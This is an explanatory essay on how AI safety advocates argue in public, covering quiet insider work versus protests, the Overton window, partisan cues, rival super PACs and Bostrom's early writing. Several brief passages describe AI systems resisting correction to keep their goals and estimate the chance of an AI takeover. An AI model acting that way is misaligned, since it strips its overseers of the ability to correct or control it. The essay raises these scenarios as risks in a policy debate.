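# Public advocacy for AI safety and the risk of politicisation

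## The dispute over how to argue for AI safety in public

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of its public argument concerns existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control. People who worry about this point out that AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than humans at most kinds of work, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems will do what their makers intend. A capable enough system might also resist attempts to correct it. They ask governments for different things depending on how serious they think the danger is. The mildest proposals would require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. Others would add licences for the largest models, or make developers liable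 for the harm their models do. The most demanding is an international pause on building more powerful systems until someone can show that continuing is safe.

People who agree about the dangers of AI disagree about how to discuss them in public. Some think careful writing and private work with officials achieve more than loud campaigning, which would turn a problem for specialists into another partisan dispute. Others doubt that specialists can prevail over a rich industry without public support.

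### From the journal article to the blockade

Academic and insider advocacy works through scholarly writing, expert advice and jobs inside governments or AI companies, without attacking opponents in public. Confrontational advocacy is public campaigning that names opponents, makes large demands or applies pressure, as in protests, hunger strikes and blunt books. Campaigners often call these the "inside game" and the "outside game". According to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the movement worked behind the scenes for most of its history, through people with jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, and some of its members have only recently tried to build a mass following.

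The two terms name the ends of a range. A journal article on loss of control is written for specialists and accuses nobody. A briefing is given directly to officials, but out of public view. An expert statement, a short text that many scientists sign, is public but relies on the signatories' standing. Someone who writes a blunt book for general readers appeals to the public directly instead of going through experts, and usually says which companies are to blame. A lawful protest outside an office brings a crowd and perhaps a camera crew, while protesters who blockade the door break the law to interrupt the work. Cases in the middle of the range are hard to label, such as a professor who uses academic standing to make a very large demand by signing a public call for a ban.

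A movement's most extreme group can also raise or lower support for its moderate groups, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. Cathy Rogers, a consultant to the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that a radical flank can help everyone working on a topic by drawing attention to it, or can tarnish the whole movement, particularly if the flank's members turn violent. Some groups have rules to guard against such damage. PauseAI, for instance, does not let its members do anything illegal.

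These are the organisations that come up most often, starting at the academic end:

- The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and which closed in 2024, produced scholarly work on existential risk, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, organised a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023.
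- The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit under the physicist Max Tegmark, published the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, worked for many years on the theory of controlling advanced AI and now campaigns publicly for an international halt.
- PauseAI, a grassroots group with branches in several countries, holds lawful protests and lobbies legislators for a pause.
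- Stop AI, from the San Francisco Bay Area, practises civil disobedience, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.
- Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman.
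- Public First, a rival network under two former members of Congress, one from each party, supports candidates who favour safety rules.

### Four things a campaign can change

When campaigners say that a letter or a protest "worked", they may mean any of four outcomes, which need not occur together: more people agree with them, more people care, people can now state more positions without ridicule, or policy has changed.

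Many Americans already agree with the advocates. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled American adults in 2026 and found that 64% think AI is developing too fast, as Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much weight people give an issue relative to others, regardless of which side they take. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in that year's congressional elections. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues, just behind gun policy, while the economy came first at 84%. So a large majority can worry about AI while most voters decide on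 other grounds.

Salience is hard to measure. In a 2024 explainer for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, Alex Kustov and James Dennison describe the two usual methods. Pollsters can ask people to name the country's most important problem, but the answers mix up how much an issue matters with how badly things are going. Or they can ask how important each issue is, but respondents can then call all of them very important, even though people can think hard about only a few at a time. Pew asked the second kind of question, so its 44% is better evidence of where AI ranks than of how many people will vote on it.

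The third outcome concerns the Overton window, the range of positions that people in politics can hold in public without being dismissed. A senator who warns of human extinction may persuade none of her colleagues, but it still matters whether they argue with her or dismiss her.

Finally, policy can change with little public attention. Transformer credits insiders with part of the European Union's AI Act and with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, neither of which needed a mass movement (President Trump later rescinded the order). Policy can also stay the same despite wide public support, as with gun control in the United States. Kustov and Dennison note that polls find majorities for gun control, but a smaller group of opponents cares far more, votes accordingly and gives money. Anyone who wants a law on AI would have to ask which side has supporters who will vote on that issue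 alone.

### Where the Overton window comes from

Advocates on every side of the AI debate invoke the Overton window, often as though it were a law of politics. Joseph Overton, an executive at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, proposed something more modest in the mid-1990s. As his colleague Lehman (2009) recalled, Overton observed that one can order the possible policies on any subject from less government intervention to more. He arranged them vertically to avoid confusion with the political left and right. At any moment, a few neighbouring policies are politically acceptable, and a politician who backs a policy outside that range risks losing the next election. Overton called this range the "window of political possibility". Lehman renamed it the Overton window after Overton's death in 2003.

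The idea of the Overton window was partly a way to raise money. Lehman explained in *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, an On the Media radio programme, that donors found it hard to see what a think tank achieved, since it has no vote in the legislature. In Michigan at the time, for example, parents who disliked the school the state had assigned to their child could only pay for a private one, and a politician who proposed vouchers for everybody might well have lost office. A think tank could argue for vouchers years in advance, until a politician could safely take up the idea. In Lehman's account, social change comes first, then political change, then policy, and politicians rarely move the window alone.

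The term "Overton window" is now also used for a different idea. In a 2015 broadcast, the television host Rachel Maddow explained the window as a reason to advocate extreme positions, because slightly less extreme ones then look moderate. Lehman rejects this, and told On the Media that the window is "not a negotiating technique". In *The myth of the Overton Window*, published in Slow Boring, the columnist Matthew Yglesias distinguishes the two ideas. In Overton's version, people come to accept an unpopular proposal because someone persuades them that it is good, whereas in the popular version the extreme proposal is there only for contrast and nobody needs to find it convincing. Yglesias thinks there is no evidence for the popular version, though he allows that Bernie Sanders's campaign for government health insurance made Joe Biden's later plan look moderate. He attributes this to Sanders's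 proposal being reasonable in itself. His counterexample is the slogan "abolish the police", which he thinks made Democratic leaders want to avoid the subject of even mild police reform.

Advocates who call for a total ban on AI because they think it is needed are doing what Overton had in mind. If they call for it to make licensing seem mild, they are relying on a contrast effect, which needs separate evidence.

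However, Lehman's account is a little too simple. An essay in The New Republic reports that Overton himself preferred arguing cogently for an "unthinkable" idea to asking for small changes to an accepted one, and the Mackinac Center says openly that it uses the concept to help promote its policies. But Overton's advice is an addition to the model, which would still hold if the advice turned out to be bad. The window describes what the public will currently accept. We can know that a pause lies outside it without knowing whether a patient report, an angry book or an accident would bring it inside.

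The same essay in The New Republic also argues that a divided United States has no national Overton window, because Republican and Democratic voters accept different ranges of policies. If that is right, a campaign could make a position on AI respectable in one party and unacceptable in the other, and it would be odd to call that simply widening the window.

### Politicisation, party and industry

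Politicisation happens when an issue handled by specialists becomes a subject of organised public conflict. Scholars of the European Union, who have studied the process closely, look for three signs of it: people attach more importance to the issue, their opinions move further apart, and more people and organisations get involved. The opposing sides need not be political parties. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU was highly politicised, but it divided both the Conservative and Labour parties internally.

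A partisan issue, more narrowly, is one on which a person's party predicts their position. The usual measure is the party gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to the same question. The gap can vary widely between questions on the same subject. In the Associated Press poll, most Democrats and most Republicans agreed that it was important to keep AI under human control, but about three-quarters of Democrats said AI is developing too fast, compared with only about half of Republicans.

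A new issue often becomes partisan through an elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that tells followers which side to take. President Trump's objection that slowing AI down would help China is one such cue. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) lists four other ways partisanship can enter a debate. The first is the definition of the problem, since AI as a threat to civil rights and AI as a race with China appeal to different voters. The second is the choice of remedy, because a new regulator revives old arguments about the size of government. The third is the choice of messenger, since both parties may listen to a professor, while a civil rights group or a technology executive makes one of them wary. The fourth is the existing policy area to which legislators attach the issue. A bill on AI in policing gets drawn into existing disputes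 over policing, so a shrewd sponsor will look for a less contentious area, a practice that Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

So far, voters as a whole trust neither party more than the other on AI. In July 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 23% of American adults agreed more with the Republicans on AI policy, 22% with the Democrats, and 51% with neither. On environmental and climate policy, only 24% agreed with neither.

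People could also come to see AI safety as a contest between companies or their funders, and judge arguments by who pays for them. This can happen even without a gap between the parties. If voters in both parties think a testing law is one AI company's scheme to burden another, bipartisan language will not help the law's supporters. The rival super PACs make it easier to see such laws this way, whatever their merits.

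An issue can gain attention without the parties drifting apart on it. The economy is an example, at least in how much weight voters give it. Before the 2022 midterm elections, 92% of voters who backed Republican candidates called the economy very important to their vote, against 65% of those who backed Democrats. In 2026 Pew Research Center found 82% and 88%, so the gap had shrunk from 27 points to six. The share rose much more among Democratic voters than it fell among Republican voters, and the two groups are roughly similar in size, so the economy became more important to voters overall. The change of president probably explains much of this, since voters worry more about the economy when the other party is in charge of it.

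Worry about AI behaved in a similar way at first. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT brought the technology to a mass public. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in both years, by 14 points and then by 13. However, people who worry about AI can still base their vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

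## Arguments for quiet and for confrontational advocacy

Advocates of quiet and confrontational approaches agree that most people worry about AI but few base their vote on it. They disagree about what would happen if someone turned that worry into organised pressure. The answer depends largely on how officials judge people they don't know and how movements behave once they grow.

### The case for staying quiet

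Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, argues that a campaign meant to widen the Overton window can narrow it. A congressional aide who covers a dozen subjects doesn't have time to check the technical arguments about AI, so she judges a proposal by whether its sponsors seem credible and whether other serious people agree with them. If the sponsors make an extreme demand, they look unreasonable, and she will then discount their modest proposals too. Levin prefers small wins that do some good in themselves and leave less to ask for next time. His example was President Biden's executive order, which made companies report on their largest models. A government office would get used to collecting the information, and it is easier to expand an office than to create one. This win proved fragile, since Trump reversed the order, though a statute would have been harder to undo.

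Levin admitted that he knew of no systematic evidence for either side, and other people with experience of Washington disputed his premises. One pointed out that Congress now passes few bills, and that those it does pass tend to be either very ambitious or huge packages that it has to pass. This seems to me only a partial reply, since a small proposal can be included in a package. Another advocate had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. They disliked visitors who didn't understand why things move slowly, but none complained of radical ideas. This is useful evidence, though officials may be too polite to tell a visitor that her ideas are crazy. Levin answered that a more radical proposal needs a better explanation and usually a more complicated procedure. Congress can amend an existing export-control law fairly easily, but creating a new agency to license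 AI models would take much more work.

Anton Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) makes a longer case. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published it two weeks before two of MIRI's leaders released *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

Leicht first argues that commitment to a definite demand holds a movement together. Members judge their leaders by progress towards that demand, so a leader who changes it looks like a traitor. But useful AI policy has to keep changing because the technology does. In 2023 campaigners might have rallied people behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but Leicht thinks that demand was already unworkable two years later. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, whereas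 nobody can see whether the probability of extinction is falling. Leicht concludes that a mass movement for AI safety would get stuck on an outdated demand or drift away from its purpose.

Leicht's historical example is the campaign for Britain to leave the EU, which united people with very different grievances behind one demand but, he says, could not unite them behind another. A reader objected that much of the same coalition had since reassembled over migration, under the same leader, complaining that elites had thwarted Brexit. So populist movements can apparently change their demands. The reader added that this rather supports Leicht's conclusion, because demands that keep growing seldom make good policy.

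Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, replies instead that campaigners needn't design policy. They tell legislators what the public wants a law to achieve, and committees and specialists write the law. Leicht thinks this gives politicians too much leeway, because a senator who hears only that people want AI regulated can vote for a popular measure that does nothing about the risk.

Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Most people who want AI regulated are thinking of jobs, the environment, inequality or their dislike of technology companies, and a mass movement would have to recruit them on those grounds. Those causes have clearer demands and wider appeal than loss of control, so they would set the movement's direction. PauseAI's experience supports the premise that many recruits would come for other reasons. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective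 social movement*, a 2026 post by PauseAI organisers, a founding director of the Australian branch estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints. When the branch talks to politicians, it always tries to bring its message back to extinction.

Another commenter on that post relayed a harsher version, in which skilled political operators do the capturing. AI companies might set up a consortium to police research, win an exemption for their own "safety" work and use the new rules to shut out competitors. The precedent is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railroads but which the railroads may have ended up using against competition. PauseAI's organisers replied that a movement can protect itself with a precise demand, trained members and organised branches. As an example, they described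 a volunteer who proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies. Within minutes, a representative from another country, who had worked on climate change, warned that companies could exploit such a scheme to look responsible. The example comes from a single meeting, and no company had yet tried to exploit such a scheme.

Another reply is that any attempt at regulation, including a private one, can be captured, and that this is a reason to do nothing only if the captured rules would be worse than no rules. Public anger will also grow whether or not safety advocates organise it. After a violent attack that safety groups condemned and some opponents of AI celebrated, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of specialists raising the alarm before they had built a broad coalition that could channel fear and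 anger into politics. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) recommends guiding existing popular energy, and warns against lecturing people whose objections to data centres contain mistakes. But a broad coalition would be hard to assemble because, as Transformer observed elsewhere, there is little cohesion between Hollywood writers who strike over AI, residents who protest against a data centre and researchers who write about superhuman machines.

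Leicht's next argument is about astroturfing, which means paying for or organising a campaign and presenting it as spontaneous. He says politicians care less about the few thousand people who phone them than about the wider public mood those people seem to represent. If wealthy donors turn out to have built the campaign, politicians can learn little about that mood from the calls, and opponents can use the discovery to dismiss genuine concern as well. He cites the Senate's 2025 vote on a moratorium that would have stopped states from making their own AI laws. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn voiced popular opposition that the moratorium's supporters could not plausibly call fake, and 99 senators voted to remove it. PauseAI had also campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht thinks Bannon's effort was so much larger that nobody noticed.

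We can't know how the vote would have gone if donors had spent the previous year organising right-wing populists, and Leicht says only that he is unsure the opposition would have carried the same weight. Politicians can also learn the public mood from polls, which reach people whom no campaigner has organised. But polls are much worse at showing who will act on an opinion, whereas a flood of calls is evidence that people will. So I think Leicht's worry is a real one about how much people care about the issue, but is weaker about how many agree.

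Finally, Leicht worries about guilt by association. Few non-experts know the arguments for AI safety, so many officials will first learn about the subject from a noisy protest. Opponents will blame researchers and policy groups for every excess by protesters, especially if the same donors fund them all. Leicht recalls how much the field suffered from its links to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor convicted of fraud, and says visible protests would be a bigger story for AI safety. Levin had seen something similar in the reaction to a 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Levin sometimes heard people mention "bombing datacenters" in a way that made milder ideas seem reasonable, and sometimes as proof that AI safety advocates were extreme or politically clumsy.

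Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly separate. Researchers have tested this in other movements. Leicht doubts that AI safety could maintain that separation. Even organisations that want to be seen as distinct have trouble doing so. PauseAI says that PauseAI US is a different body with different leaders and methods, but a commenter on its post replied that the public will credit or blame both for what either does, despite any disclaimers.

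Leicht still recommends public advocacy, but by narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as artists concerned about copyright or workers concerned about their jobs. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A group like that is at little risk of capture, because its members joined for the narrow cause. But a law on abusive images does very little about loss of control. Leicht is counting on such groups to use their political influence to support safety bills, and they may not want to.

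### The case for confrontation

Elmore thinks quiet insiders and loud outsiders need each other. A company or an official makes concessions when refusing would be worse. Outsiders make refusing worse by organising voters or publicly embarrassing a company, and insiders can then offer terms that look moderate by comparison. Without the outsiders, she argues, insiders depend on the goodwill of the companies they want to restrain. She drew the model from her earlier work in animal advocacy. The Humane League protests against the meat producer Tyson Foods, while the Good Food Institute welcomes Tyson's investment in meat grown from cells, and neither group seems to be harmed by the other's approach. She expected the same to be true for organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 these organisations relied on companies to give them access, but she thought companies would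 have to ask for testing if the public demanded it.

Elmore also points to successful campaigns in American history, such as the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the prohibition of alcohol. She concedes that it is hard to prove what caused these changes. A list of victories leaves out the campaigns that failed, and Americans repealed Prohibition after 13 years.

In practice, the two wings of AI safety don't always complement each other. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira interviewed Elmore about respected figures in the field, whom Elmore accuses by name of selling out. In Elmore's original model, outsiders put pressure on companies, but here an outsider puts pressure on the insiders. This may make cooperation harder. But open hostility would help the public tell the wings apart, which is the condition Leicht says AI safety can't meet.

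Nate Soares, MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author, wants everyone to be blunter, including people who work in policy. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners pick up on how a speaker feels, so if advocates seem embarrassed to say that AI might kill everyone, listeners will treat it as an embarrassing idea. He sees no need for embarrassment, because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have said that the danger is real. He also argues that a mild request undermines a grave warning, because people who are told that everyone might die, and that the remedy is an annual report, reasonably suspect that the speaker wants something else. Soares concludes that advocates should say what they believe, but his advice is about content, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can annoy people.

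He illustrates this with a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years.

Soares's main dispute is over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to report on safety, and which the governor vetoed in 2024. One of the people who helped draft it told Soares that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have survived if its sponsors had watered it down further. Soares drew the opposite lesson from prominent Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who were saying that AI regulation would help China or protect the largest companies from competition. He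 took this to mean that politicians saw AI regulation as ordinary industry regulation because nobody had told them clearly about the risk of extinction. He admits that he and the drafter each found support for what they already believed, so the episode can't settle the question.

Soares offers the advance praise for his book as better evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is impressive for such a blunt book, but most elected officials declined to comment, most of the celebrities who got an unsolicited email never answered, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so publicly. I take this as evidence that some influential people are ready to listen, and much weaker evidence that they are ready to act. According to MIRI, the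 drafter of SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising but still wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder, since what works in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

Critics of Soares argued that a stricter bill than SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and that officials have become more receptive mainly because AI has become more capable. Soares recalls thinking at the time that a blunter bill was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he says this may be hindsight. The two sides were partly judging SB 1047 by different standards, since its drafters wanted to pass a law and Soares wanted to widen the Overton window.

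Blunt honesty also leads people with different beliefs to say different things. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain can say "stop" without qualification. Another participant in the debate, who puts the risk nearer to 25%, said he could not, because he can imagine how a coalition to stop AI might make matters worse. He compared such a coalition to the Iranian leftists who were sure that the Shah's regime had to end but did not foresee what would replace it.

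Other critics want a mass movement but think warning of extinction is the wrong way to recruit for it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that advocates need to mobilise at least part of the public, and that the evidence suggests talk of existential risk won't achieve this. It points to films that made people care about an issue, among them *The Day After*, about nuclear war, and *Blackfish*, about captive killer whales. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) cites polls in which 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, and 80% of Americans want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. Governments in both countries have done little in response. Soares and these critics agree that quiet advocacy has failed, but disagree about what to tell the public.

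The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, argues more broadly in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that an extra person or dollar would do more good in advocacy than in research. Researchers already know many precautions that companies don't take. SaferAI, which rates the companies' risk management, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic, and a company that adopted every good practice in use in the industry would still get only 59%. According to the paper, governments don't enforce these precautions because most senior policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. AI governance in the United States also has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. CeSIA itself does advocacy, and its head warns readers to discount the argument for that reason.

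To show how much political will could matter, the essay uses estimates from one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He guessed that the chance of an AI takeover is about 45% if the world tries no harder than it does now, and about 7% under a strong international agreement that slows development. He later raised the second figure to about 19%.

The evidence that policymakers are unaware of the danger comes from CeSIA, which searched the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. According to a later count, about 7% raised some form of loss of control, but fewer than 1% described it as an existential risk. However, the essay that reports this search also describes how advocates censor themselves. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, sent an international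 consultation a joint text that named no risks, because they feared officials would stop reading. If people who believe in the danger leave it out of their submissions, counting words can't show how many believe in it.

A critic might also say that officials have heard the argument and rejected it, or that events will persuade them more easily than advocates can. The essay partly concedes the second point. Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in 2026, may have done more to make officials aware of cyber risk than all the civil society groups combined. But the officials whom CeSIA met did not extend their concern beyond cyber risk, and some asked whether it was just hype. CeSIA's head thinks an alarming event will change people's minds only if advocates have already prepared them.

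*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* favours advocacy over research, but not the confrontational kind. It is mainly about private conversations with the 100 to 1,000 people who decide AI policy, repeated by several independent visitors until the message sinks in. Its main difference from Levin's advice is that it calls for the visitors to name the worst risks.

The essay cites the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a February 2026 poll of people attending a private summit on existential risk. Respondents could choose up to three areas of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Of the 58 who answered, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14 options. The top group was advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States.

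This shows that many insiders no longer think research is what the field most lacks, but it is weak evidence about tactics, because "advocacy" could mean a private briefing or a blockade. The question was also about additional resources, so a respondent might value research highly but think it well supplied already. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and one critic of the survey estimated that the invitees represent perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another critic listed five schools of thought, including those of MIRI and PauseAI, and an attendee replied that about half were decently represented.

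John Sherman, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, objects to quiet advocacy on moral grounds. He argues that if advanced AI might kill everyone, it threatens his children as much as any expert's. In his view, people are entitled to know about a danger to their families and to have a say in the response, so no small group in San Francisco has the right to decide who hears about it. He also argues on practical grounds that politicians do nothing without mass pressure and that people trust their neighbours more than experts.

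Leicht answered that he had never wanted to keep anyone out, and that he objects only to donors and strategists who set out to build a popular movement. If the public is as concerned as Sherman believes, nobody needs to build one. I find this distinction hard to apply, since most successful movements have had funders and paid organisers. Sherman's moral point also establishes less than he wants. A right to know the danger rules out concealment, and perhaps the joint submission that named no risk, but it doesn't show that a protest informs people better than a clear newspaper article or that protesting will lead to good laws.

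### How an issue becomes partisan

Elmore regards politicisation as the biggest drawback of public campaigning, though she thinks AI will be politicised anyway. Her nightmare is that Donald Trump says he wants to "pause AI", the phrase immediately becomes a sign of loyalty to him, and his opponents start to side with AI companies.

The political scientist John Zaller explained how such an elite cue works in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Most people pay little attention to politics and get their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from the messages that reach them. A person must first receive a message, which is more likely if she follows the news, and then accept it, which is less likely if she recognises that it comes from the other side. The chance that the message changes her mind is the product of these two probabilities.

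Suppose, with invented figures, that attentive voters receive 80% of messages and accept 90% of those from their own party's leaders but only 10% of those from the other party's. Their own leaders then persuade them 72% of the time, and the opposing leaders 8%. Inattentive voters receive only 20% of messages. They don't notice the party label, so they accept half of what they receive from either side, and each side persuades them 10% of the time. When the two parties' leaders disagree, attentive voters split along party lines and inattentive voters hardly do. When the leaders agree, attentive voters in both parties move the same way. Zaller found this pattern in opinion on the Vietnam War. Well-informed liberals and conservatives both supported the war while leaders of both parties did, and they divided once the leaders divided.

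On this theory, a book or a protest won't divide the parties unless it leads their leaders to take opposite sides. In the fight over the moratorium on state laws, Republican voters heard conflicting cues because Bannon and Blackburn opposed a measure that other Republicans had proposed. The theory doesn't account for the fact that leaders also watch what their voters think. When leaders and voters move together, we can't tell from a survey alone who followed whom.

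Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, studied how issues come to party leaders' attention. On most issues, a small group of officials, legislators and interest groups usually controls policy. They agree on what the problem is and make small adjustments. Outsiders who dislike the results try to change how people see the issue, and take it to a different court, committee or level of government where that group has less control. The publicity from each move draws in more people, who take the issue to further forums. Eventually party leaders have to take positions, and policy can change abruptly.

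One of their cases was American nuclear power. In the 1950s, a federal commission, a friendly congressional committee and the industry largely controlled it. Critics then took their doubts about safety to the courts, the states and other committees, and press coverage turned hostile. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Such a change doesn't necessarily favour reformers. Gun control was mainly a matter for specialists in crime until activists took over the National Rifle Association in 1977 and made it a fight about constitutional rights. Some states have since tightened their gun laws, and others have loosened them.

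The implications of these findings depend on what an advocate wants. Specialists working quietly can produce a reporting requirement, but probably not an international halt, because abrupt changes of that kind come out of open conflict. But an advocate who thinks only drastic measures will be enough also has more to lose if one political party turns against them permanently.

### An invented vote

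A campaign can both help and hurt a bill. Imagine a legislature with 50 members from each of two parties, where a bill needs 60 votes to pass. At first, 33 members of each party support an AI safety bill. It would pass with 66 votes, but the leaders who control the timetable have put more pressing business first. Then a public campaign makes AI a major issue, and the leaders agree to a vote. The campaign wins over nine more members of Party A but loses some of the bill's supporters in Party B.

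| | Party A | Party B | Total | If 60 votes are needed | If 51 votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 33 | 33 | 66 | Never scheduled | Never scheduled |
| Campaign, milder split | 42 | 18 | 60 | Passes | Passes |
| Campaign, sharper split | 42 | 12 | 54 | Fails | Passes |

With 42 votes from Party A, the bill needs 18 from Party B under the 60-vote rule, so the campaign can lose up to 15 of its original 33 supporters in Party B. Under a simple majority, the bill needs only nine Party B votes, so the campaign can lose up to 24. The same sharp split therefore defeats the bill under the 60-vote rule but not under a simple majority.

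The comparison also depends on how likely the bill was to get a vote without a campaign. Suppose quiet advocates had a 10% chance of getting it scheduled, and the campaign makes a vote certain. For this one bill, the campaign is worth running if the chance of keeping at least 18 supporters in Party B is above 10%. The case for the campaign is weaker over the longer term, because members who have publicly voted against one bill may find it awkward to support the next. Much also depends on who controls the timetable. If Party B does, and 38 of its 50 members now oppose the bill, its leaders have even more reason not to schedule it.

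Real legislatures differ in the same way. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes to end debate, so a campaign there has to keep many supporters in both parties. Overriding a president's veto takes 67 votes if every senator votes, one more than even the quiet coalition in the example had. The British House of Commons and most American state legislatures pass ordinary bills by simple majority, so a campaign can succeed there by appealing mainly to the governing party, unless a governor vetoes the bill, as California's did with SB 1047.

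## The record of academic and insider advocacy

Scholars wrote about the dangers of advanced AI long before anyone protested about them. Nick Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile, reports that his readers then were mainly transhumanists, people who hope that technology will free humanity from disease, ageing and death. Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in a journal article in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. By 2023 governments were discussing the same ideas at summits.

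### Bostrom's way of arguing

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) set out much of the later argument in a few pages. He argued that nobody had good grounds for ignoring the chance that superintelligence would arrive within the lifetime of some people then living, though he did not claim that it was near. He also argued that the stakes made even a small chance worth serious thought.

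Bostrom argued that if a superintelligence has a definite top goal, it has a reason to keep that goal, since a machine with a new goal would no longer pursue the old one. If it also plans far better than people do, they may be unable to stop it, so the goal its designers choose at the start might last forever. His example was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He imagined this happening because "a well-meaning team of programmers" made a big mistake. He also warned that developers might deliberately build a superintelligence to serve only themselves, but he accused no actual person or company of planning it.

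The book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the same tone. In the preface, which a reader's blog reproduces in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), Bostrom says that many of his points are "probably wrong", and he adds in an endnote that he doesn't know which ones. He half apologises for the "unsightly smudge" of words like "possibly" and "might" on his pages, though he says he placed each one carefully. But he also says that the alternative views are substantially worse, including the usual view that we can ignore superintelligence for now.

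Bostrom concludes by comparing humanity to small children playing with a bomb, many of them with their own trigger, and expects that "some little idiot" will press one to see what happens. This warning is about as grave as anything on a protester's placard, but the book is non-confrontational in how it assigns blame and addresses readers. The children represent all of us, and the danger comes from our immaturity and the number of triggers. Bostrom adds that he is not prescribing fanaticism, and asks for all of humanity's resourcefulness in solving the problem.

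Khatchadourian thought that Bostrom preferred to act as "a cartographer rather than a polemicist", and that the book perhaps showed a fear of being forthright. As a practical reason for caution, Bostrom told him that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject and that serious academics stayed away for fear of being mistaken for cranks.

Bostrom told Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that he wanted the people who build AI and the people who worry about its safety to become a single community. If developers felt they were being painted as villains, he could imagine them closing ranks and denying any risk, so as not to give ammunition to "fear-mongers". He acted on this concern when he addressed AI engineers at the Royal Society in London in 2015. According to Khatchadourian, he began by saying that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity, and he avoided talk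 of existential risk while pressing the engineers to think about ethical design.

### A closed meeting and an open letter

The book became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk recommended it in a tweet on 3 August 2014 (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). Bill Gates also recommended it, and the physicist Stephen Hawking repeated its warning. These endorsements drew attention from wealthy people and the press, but none of the three men was an AI researcher, and many AI researchers were unimpressed, including one who compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

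Researchers had already discussed the question among themselves. In 2008–09 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of their main professional association, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar in California. Most members doubted that a machine could improve itself so quickly that it left human intelligence far behind, a scenario known as an "intelligence explosion". They thought near-term problems deserved more attention, and some feared that the meeting might cause unfounded alarm. Bart Selman of Cornell University, who co-organised the panel, told Khatchadourian that the mood was "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

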